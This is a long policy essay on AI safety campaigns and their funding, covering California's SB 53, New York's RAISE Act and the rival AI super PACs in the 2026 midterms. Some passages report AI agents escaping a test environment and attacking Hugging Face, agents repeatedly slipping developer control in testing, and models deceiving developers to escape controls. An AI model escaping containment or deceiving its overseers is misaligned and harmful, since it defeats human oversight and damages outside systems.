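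AI safety donors did not build this movement. In November 2026 NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities had voted to restrict data centers, on the same day that two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The local votes create enforceable limits, which the pause groups have never won, but only on where a company may build, and a developer refused by one town can look for another. They don't restrict how powerful a model may be or set the tests it must pass.

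PauseAI has kept its distance from general anti-AI feeling, partly because it expects the industry to portray opponents of data centers as saboteurs. Irreplaceable has drawn on that feeling. Food & Water Watch was a partner in its October walkout, and protesters outside OpenAI held signs about water. This approach could reach many more people, but politicians might satisfy them with cheaper electricity instead of AI regulation.

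Pressure to slow down also came from inside the industry. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. About a tenth as many had publicly supported SB 1047 two years earlier, when signing put some of them at odds with their employers. Irreplaceable's page for its walkout also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

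Campaigners can fairly claim that they took public fear of AI seriously before the big funders did, but they can't show that they caused it. People turned against data centers over local costs, and the employees who signed the letter had watched AI agents break into outside systems that summer, which frightened them more directly than a march could. The reluctant funders also have trouble claiming credit. The letter fits Muehlhauser's view that insiders produce most of the progress, but these insiders worked for the developers, and the Washington policy groups that the funders had supported did not have to persuade them that AI was dangerous.

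The events of July 2026 also came close to the shock that PauseAI had been preparing for, but they did not bring large crowds to protests. Stop the AI Race drew about 400 people in San Francisco as the agents' attack on Hugging Face was beginning, before anyone outside knew of it, and about 150 in November. A skeptical funder could see this as a sign that few people wanted to join the movement and that funding it would have been a waste. Fournes could reply that he had asked for organizers before the chance came, and that his group had four months of money left when it did. Nobody paid for a larger movement, so there is no way to tell who is right.

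## 2025: Anthropic endorses California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, what a better law would look like. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued publicly against SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

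The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It wanted legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of older technology such as search engines. It recommended that developers report accidents and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that the law protect whistleblowers, and it favored independent evaluation. To support disclosure, it pointed to the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. A California Senate press release quotes the report's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. Newsom had asked for evidence in his veto message, and supporters of a new bill could now cite a panel he had chosen.

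According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and the Senate passed it on 28 May. The vote was 37 to 0, but the working group had not yet finished. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reports that Wiener's office then changed the bill to follow the final report more closely. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how senators felt about the finished law.

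### A law about disclosure

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations but puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use only internally. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, but they must still report incidents.

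| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow it |
| Risky releases | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
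| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who handle serious safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%; uncapped damages as well | $1 million per violation |

The law sets no minimum standard for how good a framework has to be. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. It could also replace a strong framework with a weaker one, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

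SB 53 is stricter than its predecessor in one way, since the attorney general can seek a fine whenever a developer breaks its own plan or fails to report an incident, even without harm or an imminent threat. But the fines are small, at most 0.2 percent of revenue per violation for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The bill was stronger until its last week. On 5 September Wiener amended it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill had become narrower in order to address opponents' concerns. The amendments:

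- removed outside audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- took contractors, including outside testers, out of the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- ended the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, leaving the state's technology department to make recommendations each year;
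- preempted city and county rules on frontier models.

Losing the audits took the bill further from the working group's advice, though Wiener had revised it to follow that advice.

### The sponsors and the first developer

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Legislature lists all three SB 53 sponsors as the bill's source, but its analyses don't name their donors. Jaan Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute have both supported Encode, so some AI safety money backed the bill. The legislative record doesn't show who funded the other two sponsors' work or how much the campaign cost.

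By September the committee listed more than 50 supporters, including AI safety groups, the state's labor federation, Common Sense Media and several parents' groups. Encode appeared under three names. The list also included the Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money that year. Anthropic, the only frontier developer listed, endorsed the bill on 8 September. KQED called it the first large AI company to do so.

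The bill was eight months old when Anthropic endorsed it, three days after the amendments and five days before the final vote. The Assembly passed it with 59 votes, and the Senate agreed on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Both margins were large enough to override a veto, which the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 had not been. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The endorsement may have made signing easier for him, since he worried about driving AI companies away, but he had set up the process that shaped the bill and might well have signed it anyway.

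Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. It argued that, without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

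Anthropic also said that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The last proposal resembles the power that the attorney general had just lost. Anthropic did not ask for the audits or the higher fines to be restored.

### What the other developers asked for

OpenAI's main public document from the period was a letter to Newsom that never mentions SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), written by the company's global affairs chief, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already promised to sign the code and was working with the federal Center for AI Standards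 and Innovation, which evaluates models for national security risks.

The European code is a way of complying with a binding law, but an agreement with the federal center is voluntary. Under Lehane's proposal, a developer could have satisfied a binding state rule by making a voluntary commitment. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of the idea, in which the Office of Emergency Services may accept federal rules or guidance in place of the state's if they are at least as strict. Lehane also argued that states lack the expertise and access to secret information needed to test models. That would be a good objection to a state testing program, but SB 53 didn't create one.

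OpenAI (2025) introduced the letter by warning that about 1,000 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that slowed innovation without improving safety. OpenAI is not among the opponents registered with the Assembly committee, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill.

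Meta and Google do not appear on the committee's list either, for or against. Their views are clearer at the federal level, where in August 2025 both companies, along with OpenAI, were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Google also belongs to Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed SB 53 outright. Membership is weak evidence of a company's view of one bill, though it lets the company oppose a bill without signing anything.

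The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener changed it further. Their joint letter objected to fines of $1 million for possible paperwork errors and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. It called the whistleblower rules unnecessary, since existing law protects people who report illegal conduct. That argument is incomplete, because the working group had noted that a dangerous decision can violate a company's safety policy without breaking any law.

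The associations also complained that the bill ignored small developers with dangerous models, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The working group had similarly warned against thresholds based on company size. But the letter overstated the problem, since smaller developers above the computing threshold still had to report incidents. The requested change would have brought more companies under the main duties, probably making the bill harder to pass.

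### Do developers support binding rules?

Anthropic was the only developer to endorse SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The bill was mild, a panel chosen by the governor had recommended its approach, and it exempted start-ups from the main duties. If developers in general were willing to support binding rules, several should have endorsed it.

Perhaps developers support only rules that cost them little. This is what we would expect from the Firm A example, and Anthropic's remark about formalizing existing practice fits. The timing fits too, since the company endorsed the bill after the audit requirement was removed. But it may have been waiting for the final text, as companies often do.

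But the low cost of compliance does not explain why the others held back. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did most of what the bill required, as Anthropic said, complying would have cost them little too. They may have held back partly because they feared a patchwork of differing state laws. A company that expects dozens of states to copy California will consider the cost of complying with all of their laws. Anthropic had the same reason to fear this and said that it preferred a federal law, but it backed the bill anyway.

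A small change to the Firm A example shows what Anthropic might gain. Suppose A and its rivals all spend 10 on safety now, and a law requires them to keep doing so, which changes nobody's costs at first. If there is an even chance that competition would otherwise push the rivals down to 2, the law costs each rival an expected 4. A still gains 0.25 for each unit of cost to its rivals, so its expected gain is 1. A should support the law if it expects paperwork and lawsuits to cost it less than 1, while a rival that thinks it may want to cut its safety spending should oppose the law. This is roughly Anthropic's argument about competition, stated in commercial terms. SB 53 provides only part of the benefit, though, because it lets developers weaken their plans if they do so publicly.

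Anthropic does seem to differ from the other developers, but the evidence from 2025 fits either conviction or a longer view of its own interests. A better test would be a rule that made Anthropic do something expensive that it wasn't already doing. Its request that regulators be able to update rules comes closer to that test, since they could later tighten the rules on Anthropic too, but making the request in an announcement required no sacrifice. Independent groups spent eight months on SB 53 before a developer supported it, and there is no public record of Anthropic paying for the campaign. The bill therefore gives little reason to doubt the comparative-advantage argument's claim about who pays.

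### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress. Like SB 53, RAISE required safety plans and incident reports. According to a comparison by the California Assembly's privacy committee, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, protected contractors as well as employees, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 had.

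Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Hochul asked for the changes after technology companies lobbied her for a weaker bill, but it isn't clear which changes came from the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027.

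The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York used it as one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, and later backed the New York law and a similar one in Illinois. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over SB 53, found its new support "a little funny".

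Cost explains this change better than conviction does. Once California required a safety framework and incident reports, every large developer had to produce them, so similar requirements in a second state added little expense. A matching law also reduced the risk of conflicting state rules. If this is right, the first binding rule is the hardest to win, and developers are then more willing to support similar ones. OpenAI's request in August 2026 that SB 53 also cover models still in training fits this pattern, because the company had just strengthened its own monitoring and security at what it called "great cost". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors and still be necessary.

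### Compliance since January 2026

Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer and less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer follows such a plan. Incident reports, whistleblower reports to the attorney general and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law.

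In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' role. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also count, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The September 2025 amendment that limited some incidents to those causing actual harm may have removed the provision that would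 have covered the attack.

In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 might still be relevant. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

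No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major lab had found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But if the 80 incidents happened as Bonta describes, a wider reporting rule might have let the state learn of them without subpoenas. The Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature its first summary of reported incidents in January 2027, without naming the developers involved.

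## August 2025 to November 2026: rival election funds

In August 2025, while California's Assembly was still considering SB 53, opponents of state AI laws started Leading the Future, a super PAC for the 2026 congressional elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that it had $100 million to spend on AI-friendly candidates of both parties. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 to support friendly candidates and defeat its critics. Leading the Future wants Congress to pass one national AI standard that overrides state laws.

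Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Its founders, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, are former members of Congress, one a Democrat and the other a Republican. Public First wants stricter rules and opposes preemption unless Congress provides adequate safeguards of its own. The two networks look much alike on paper, as Citation Needed, the project of the technology writer Molly White, lays out:

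| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Peter Lofgren of Anthropic, $999,900 |

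### From donor to advertisement

Anyone can trace most of Leading the Future's money through its super PACs' filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). In early 2026, American Mission, one of those super PACs, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer running for Congress, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). American Mission had received $5 million from Leading the Future in December 2025, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC data, lists Leading the Future's donors. A viewer could trace the advertisement to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans in two steps, although the name American Mission does not suggest a link to AI.

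The money can be traced only as far as Build American AI, which takes money from Leading the Future but runs issue campaigns. The network pays for most of its election advertising through the super PACs.

Public First, by contrast, gets its election money mainly from its 501(c)(4). Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September 2026, and Transformer's list of its donors includes two entries for Public First Action totaling $15.4 million. About three-quarters of the committee's money therefore came from donors whose names are not public.

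The rest came from named donors. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his $1 million to the lead super PAC. That committee received $3.41 million in the second quarter of 2026 and paid out $3.36 million (FEC, 2026). It sent $3.3 million of this to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. So Amodei's gift probably helped pay for the advertisements Jobs and Democracy was running in New York that June.

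### What Anthropic's $40 million could buy

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, the company said that few organized efforts were helping people who understood what was at stake, while large sums went to the other side. It said Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". Anthropic's reasoning is close to the comparative-advantage argument, though in this case a frontier developer was making it.

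Bloomberg presented the gift as campaign money in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and most other outlets made the same assumption. In April a reporter asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from contributing to federal campaigns. Anthropic replied that it had restricted the money from being used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction in the two months since the announcement.

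On 21 July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and described the terms more broadly, saying that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The filings are consistent with this account. Transformer lists $40 million in company gifts, all to Public First Action and none to a super PAC. The early reports were therefore wrong about the terms, though outsiders still depend on the two organizations' word for how Public First Action spent the money.

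The gifts probably helped candidates anyway. A group that no longer has to pay for its own polling and public education can put more of its other money into elections. The tax rules strengthen this effect, because the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s campaigning is usually just under half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could legally spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Without Anthropic's money, those donors would also have had to fund a matching amount of education.

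It is also hard to separate education from campaigning. In its advertisements, Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. Advertisements like these don't tell anyone how to vote, so the IRS may not count them as campaigning.

After the New York primary in June, and before Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given at most a quarter of that. Even after the second gift, its share can't have been much more than 40 percent, so Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic overstates Anthropic's share. The public knows almost nothing about who gave the remaining $60 million. Independent donors may have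 supplied most of the campaign's money, but if much of the $60 million came from people who got rich at AI companies, the campaign was less independent of the industry than it looks.

### Personal money and company money

Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave $5.29 million of their own money, by Transformer's count. About $3.4 million went to the Public First super PACs and $790,000 to DREAM NYC, a committee active in the New York race. Most of the rest went straight to candidates, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado. A donor may give a candidate only $7,000 across a primary and a general election, but the candidate decides how to spend it, whereas candidates don't control super PAC money. Employees also fund AnthroPAC, a company committee that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)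 described in April. It may give to candidates of both parties, and each employee can contribute up to $5,000 a year. By Transformer's count, it had received $360,074.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded committee. It also said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represented its views.

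Nothing in the records contradicts the statement about company money. But $25 million from a company's president will influence what lawmakers think the company wants, whatever the company says. Reuters pointed out in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) that Brockman signed President Trump's voluntary safety accord on OpenAI's behalf in September, while the group he had funded was still supporting candidates who opposed strict rules. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenAI.

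Anthropic gave much more company money than OpenAI, but its people gave far less to election committees than the Brockmans. The couple gave $25 million to Leading the Future, nearly five times what Amodei and all other Anthropic donors combined gave to the committees and campaigns on Transformer's list.

### The race for New York's 12th district

Both networks spent more on the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan than on any other race. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He wanted mandatory reporting and independent testing for frontier models, and contingency plans that might include a way to shut down AI development in a catastrophe. In April he also proposed a tax on AI use and on shares in the largest AI companies to fund payments to people who lost their jobs.

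His main opponent was Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and to Governor Kathy Hochul, both of whom endorsed Lasher. Michael Bloomberg, who had funded campaigns against tobacco and for gun control, spent at least $10 million on Lasher's behalf.

Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reported that Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, and compared this with Fairshake's campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat Brown, partly to warn other politicians. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells to government agencies, and for taking donations from its employees. They also attacked him for having the support of rival super PACs.

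Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. The other side spent more than twice as much: over $13 million from Jobs and Democracy, $3.3 million from a committee funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC. Employees of AI companies gave his campaign another $450,000 directly. Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.9 million on the race by 10 June, when it reported two purchases worth $421,789 (FEC, *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026), so it must have spent roughly $9 million more in the last two weeks.

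Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June, with about 34 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Jack Schlossberg came third with about 11 percent.

It is hard to say what effect either side's money had. On Kalshi, a prediction market, Bores had a 10 percent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent on the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an April poll, and the gap was four points or less in the May polls. He may have gained ground during his opponents' attacks because of the press coverage they brought him, the advertisements for him, or simply because more voters had heard of him. Without Leading the Future's $8 million, he might have won or remained an obscure assemblyman.

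Lasher's victory did not give Leading the Future an ally either. He had promised to support a national moratorium on data center construction, and he told the "two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them.

### After the primary

The defeat helped the losing side raise money. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, and Anthropic made its second gift four weeks after the vote. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC founded by Democratic organizers and backed by technology workers, also began raising money to oppose Leading the Future.

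The Brockmans backed out in September of a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Employees had warned in internal messages that the connection was hurting the company's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported, citing Semafor. The complaints began before the primary. Inc. (2026) reported that employees had questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, about Leading the Future at a meeting in May.

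In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democrat among Leading the Future's named funders, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. If the $8 million campaign against Bores drove these donors away, it may have cost the group much more than that. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

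### November

Democrats won the midterm elections decisively. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Public First's candidates won ten of 17 congressional races and Leading the Future's won 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled. Wiener and Rutinel were among Public First's winners. Carson had planned for the group to spend in 50 to 60 races, far more than it did, according to a news article on the website of Ted Lieu's office.

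In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published five days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Its one large gamble was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and Building the Future, a new committee in the same network, spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator, Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did Republicans in Montana and North Carolina whom American Mission had supported with more than $500,000 each, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

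### Why the totals differ

Journalists' totals for the two networks run from about $50 million to almost $120 million, because they are counting different things.

| Source | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only |
| UA.News | $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries only |
| Citation Needed | $37.3 million | Leading the Future, spending for or against federal candidates |
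| Stan | $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races |
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Leading the Future |
| NDTV Profit | More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count |

The figures for Leading the Future can be reconciled. Its super PACs raised $80.8 million and had just over $20 million left, so they spent about $60 million. Of this, $37.3 million paid for advertisements and other direct spending on federal candidates. The rest presumably went to staff, consultants, Build American AI and state races, which FEC totals for federal races leave out. The state spending included more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Bloomberg's figure of $54 million falls between the $37.3 million and the $60 million.

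The group's own fundraising claims differ more from the records. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. That is about $60 million more than its super PACs ever disclosed. The total includes the nonprofit's money and may include pledges such as the $25 million that the Brockmans later withdrew.

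Public First's $63 million is harder to check. If the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries and Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, Public First's committees spent about $23 million. They spent little on the general election, so about $40 million of the $63 million does not appear as direct spending on candidates. Some of it may have gone to issue advertisements, state races, staff or gifts to other committees, including $3 million to one that supported Wiener.

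The gap is about the size of Anthropic's two gifts, which may be a coincidence. If Public First did include Anthropic's money, its stated midterm spending contained money that Anthropic says could not be used to influence an election. Both statements could be legally accurate, because the law counts advertisements as election spending only if they come close enough to asking for a vote.

The same difference explains the two totals for the Bores race. Bloomberg reported $8 million spent against him and $15 million for him, $23 million in all, while Sledge found $21.3 million in the FEC records. Transformer's total of more than $27 million also includes committees outside the two networks.

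### What the money may have influenced

Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly chose candidates who were going to win. If, to use invented odds, 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97 percent chance without its help and the other eight had a 30 percent chance, they would win about 41 races on average, or 85 percent, even if the group spent nothing. Public First's 59 percent is equally weak evidence. It backed several Republicans in a year when voters were angry with the president's party about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and no position on AI was likely to save them.

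Research on campaign spending gives both networks a reason to prefer primaries. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, and found that an extra $100,000 raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on people's choice of candidate in general elections. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising matters more in races for lower offices than for president. None of these studies covers a primary with $27 million of outside spending, where the two sides' advertisements may largely cancel out.

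Supporting safe candidates makes more sense as a way to gain access to them. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the offices learned that the attendees were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. A super PAC cannot give directly to a candidate, so the effect may be weaker, but members know who paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future can also get much of what it wants by blocking a law. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

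Some of the candidates it supported have already taken positions its funders dislike. Donalds came out in favor of state AI rules that they oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000 in support, talks more about preserving innovation, but he may have held that view before he got the money.

Exit polls suggest that politicians have more to fear from voters than from the industry's money. Besides the two-thirds who expected AI to do more harm than good, 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The 56 percent figure probably exaggerates the importance of AI, since it includes concern about data centers, which are also a local fight over electricity and land, and a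 voter can call any number of things a major factor. Public First can't take credit for the figure either, because it advertised in only a few districts.

Some legislators could still keep quiet for fear of becoming the next Bores, and election results would not show it. But Sherrod Brown's example, which was supposed to frighten them, has lost some of its force. He ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to stop him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

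## 2023 to 2026: the case against campaigns driven by funders

Critics of AI safety campaigns object to the rules the campaigners want, to the people who fund them, or to how they spend the money. Answering one objection often leaves the others unanswered. A good law protects people regardless of who funded the campaign for it, but that doesn't justify a donor hiding their role, and a donor who is open about their role can still fund a campaign for a bad law.

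### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder Sacks was replying to, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

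In August 2026, after he had left the White House, Sacks warned that Dario Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks expected AI models to wait in long queues for approval while China continued without such limits.

The charge that Anthropic drove state AI regulation is mostly wrong. States began passing AI laws years before the company existed, and in California it offered its support late in the campaigns for both SB 1047 and SB 53.

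The charge that Anthropic's support for regulation hurts startups is more serious. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. By then, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion, 14 times the law's $500 million threshold. He had earlier said that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*.

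Startups dispute how much such exemptions protect them, according to Lawfare. A growing company could lose its exemption, for example, or its customers might demand the same paperwork anyway. But publishing a safety plan is a small expense for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

Anthropic's proposals bind Anthropic too, as Amodei points out, but a law can bind a company that supports it and still hurt its rivals more. The 2009 tobacco law bound Philip Morris, which supported it, and probably hurt the company's rivals more. Under SB 53 the large developers bear similar costs, since most of them already published safety plans. A licensing or testing agency could be different, because a long queue would do the most damage to whichever developer was least able to wait. Amodei says he tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones, but Anthropic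 would have more staff to deal with such an agency than a new competitor would.

Kahn answered Sacks by comparing AI to the restaurant industry. Restaurants have to follow many rules, and big chains probably find this easier, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that a regulated industry can be competitive, but not that AI would be, since a handful of companies train frontier models and computing costs already keep most others out.

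Sacks's charge is about policy, and legislators can test it by reading the bill and working out who would pay. Motives matter more when legislators can't judge a technical rule themselves and have to rely on whoever recommends it. The charge also has little bearing on independent funders, who were paying for work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, unless they share Anthropic's interests.

### Donors who own part of Anthropic

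Several of the funders have a financial interest. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In late 2025, Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million and reported that he and Cari Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025. Tuna said this would let them put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) also describes the transfer. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

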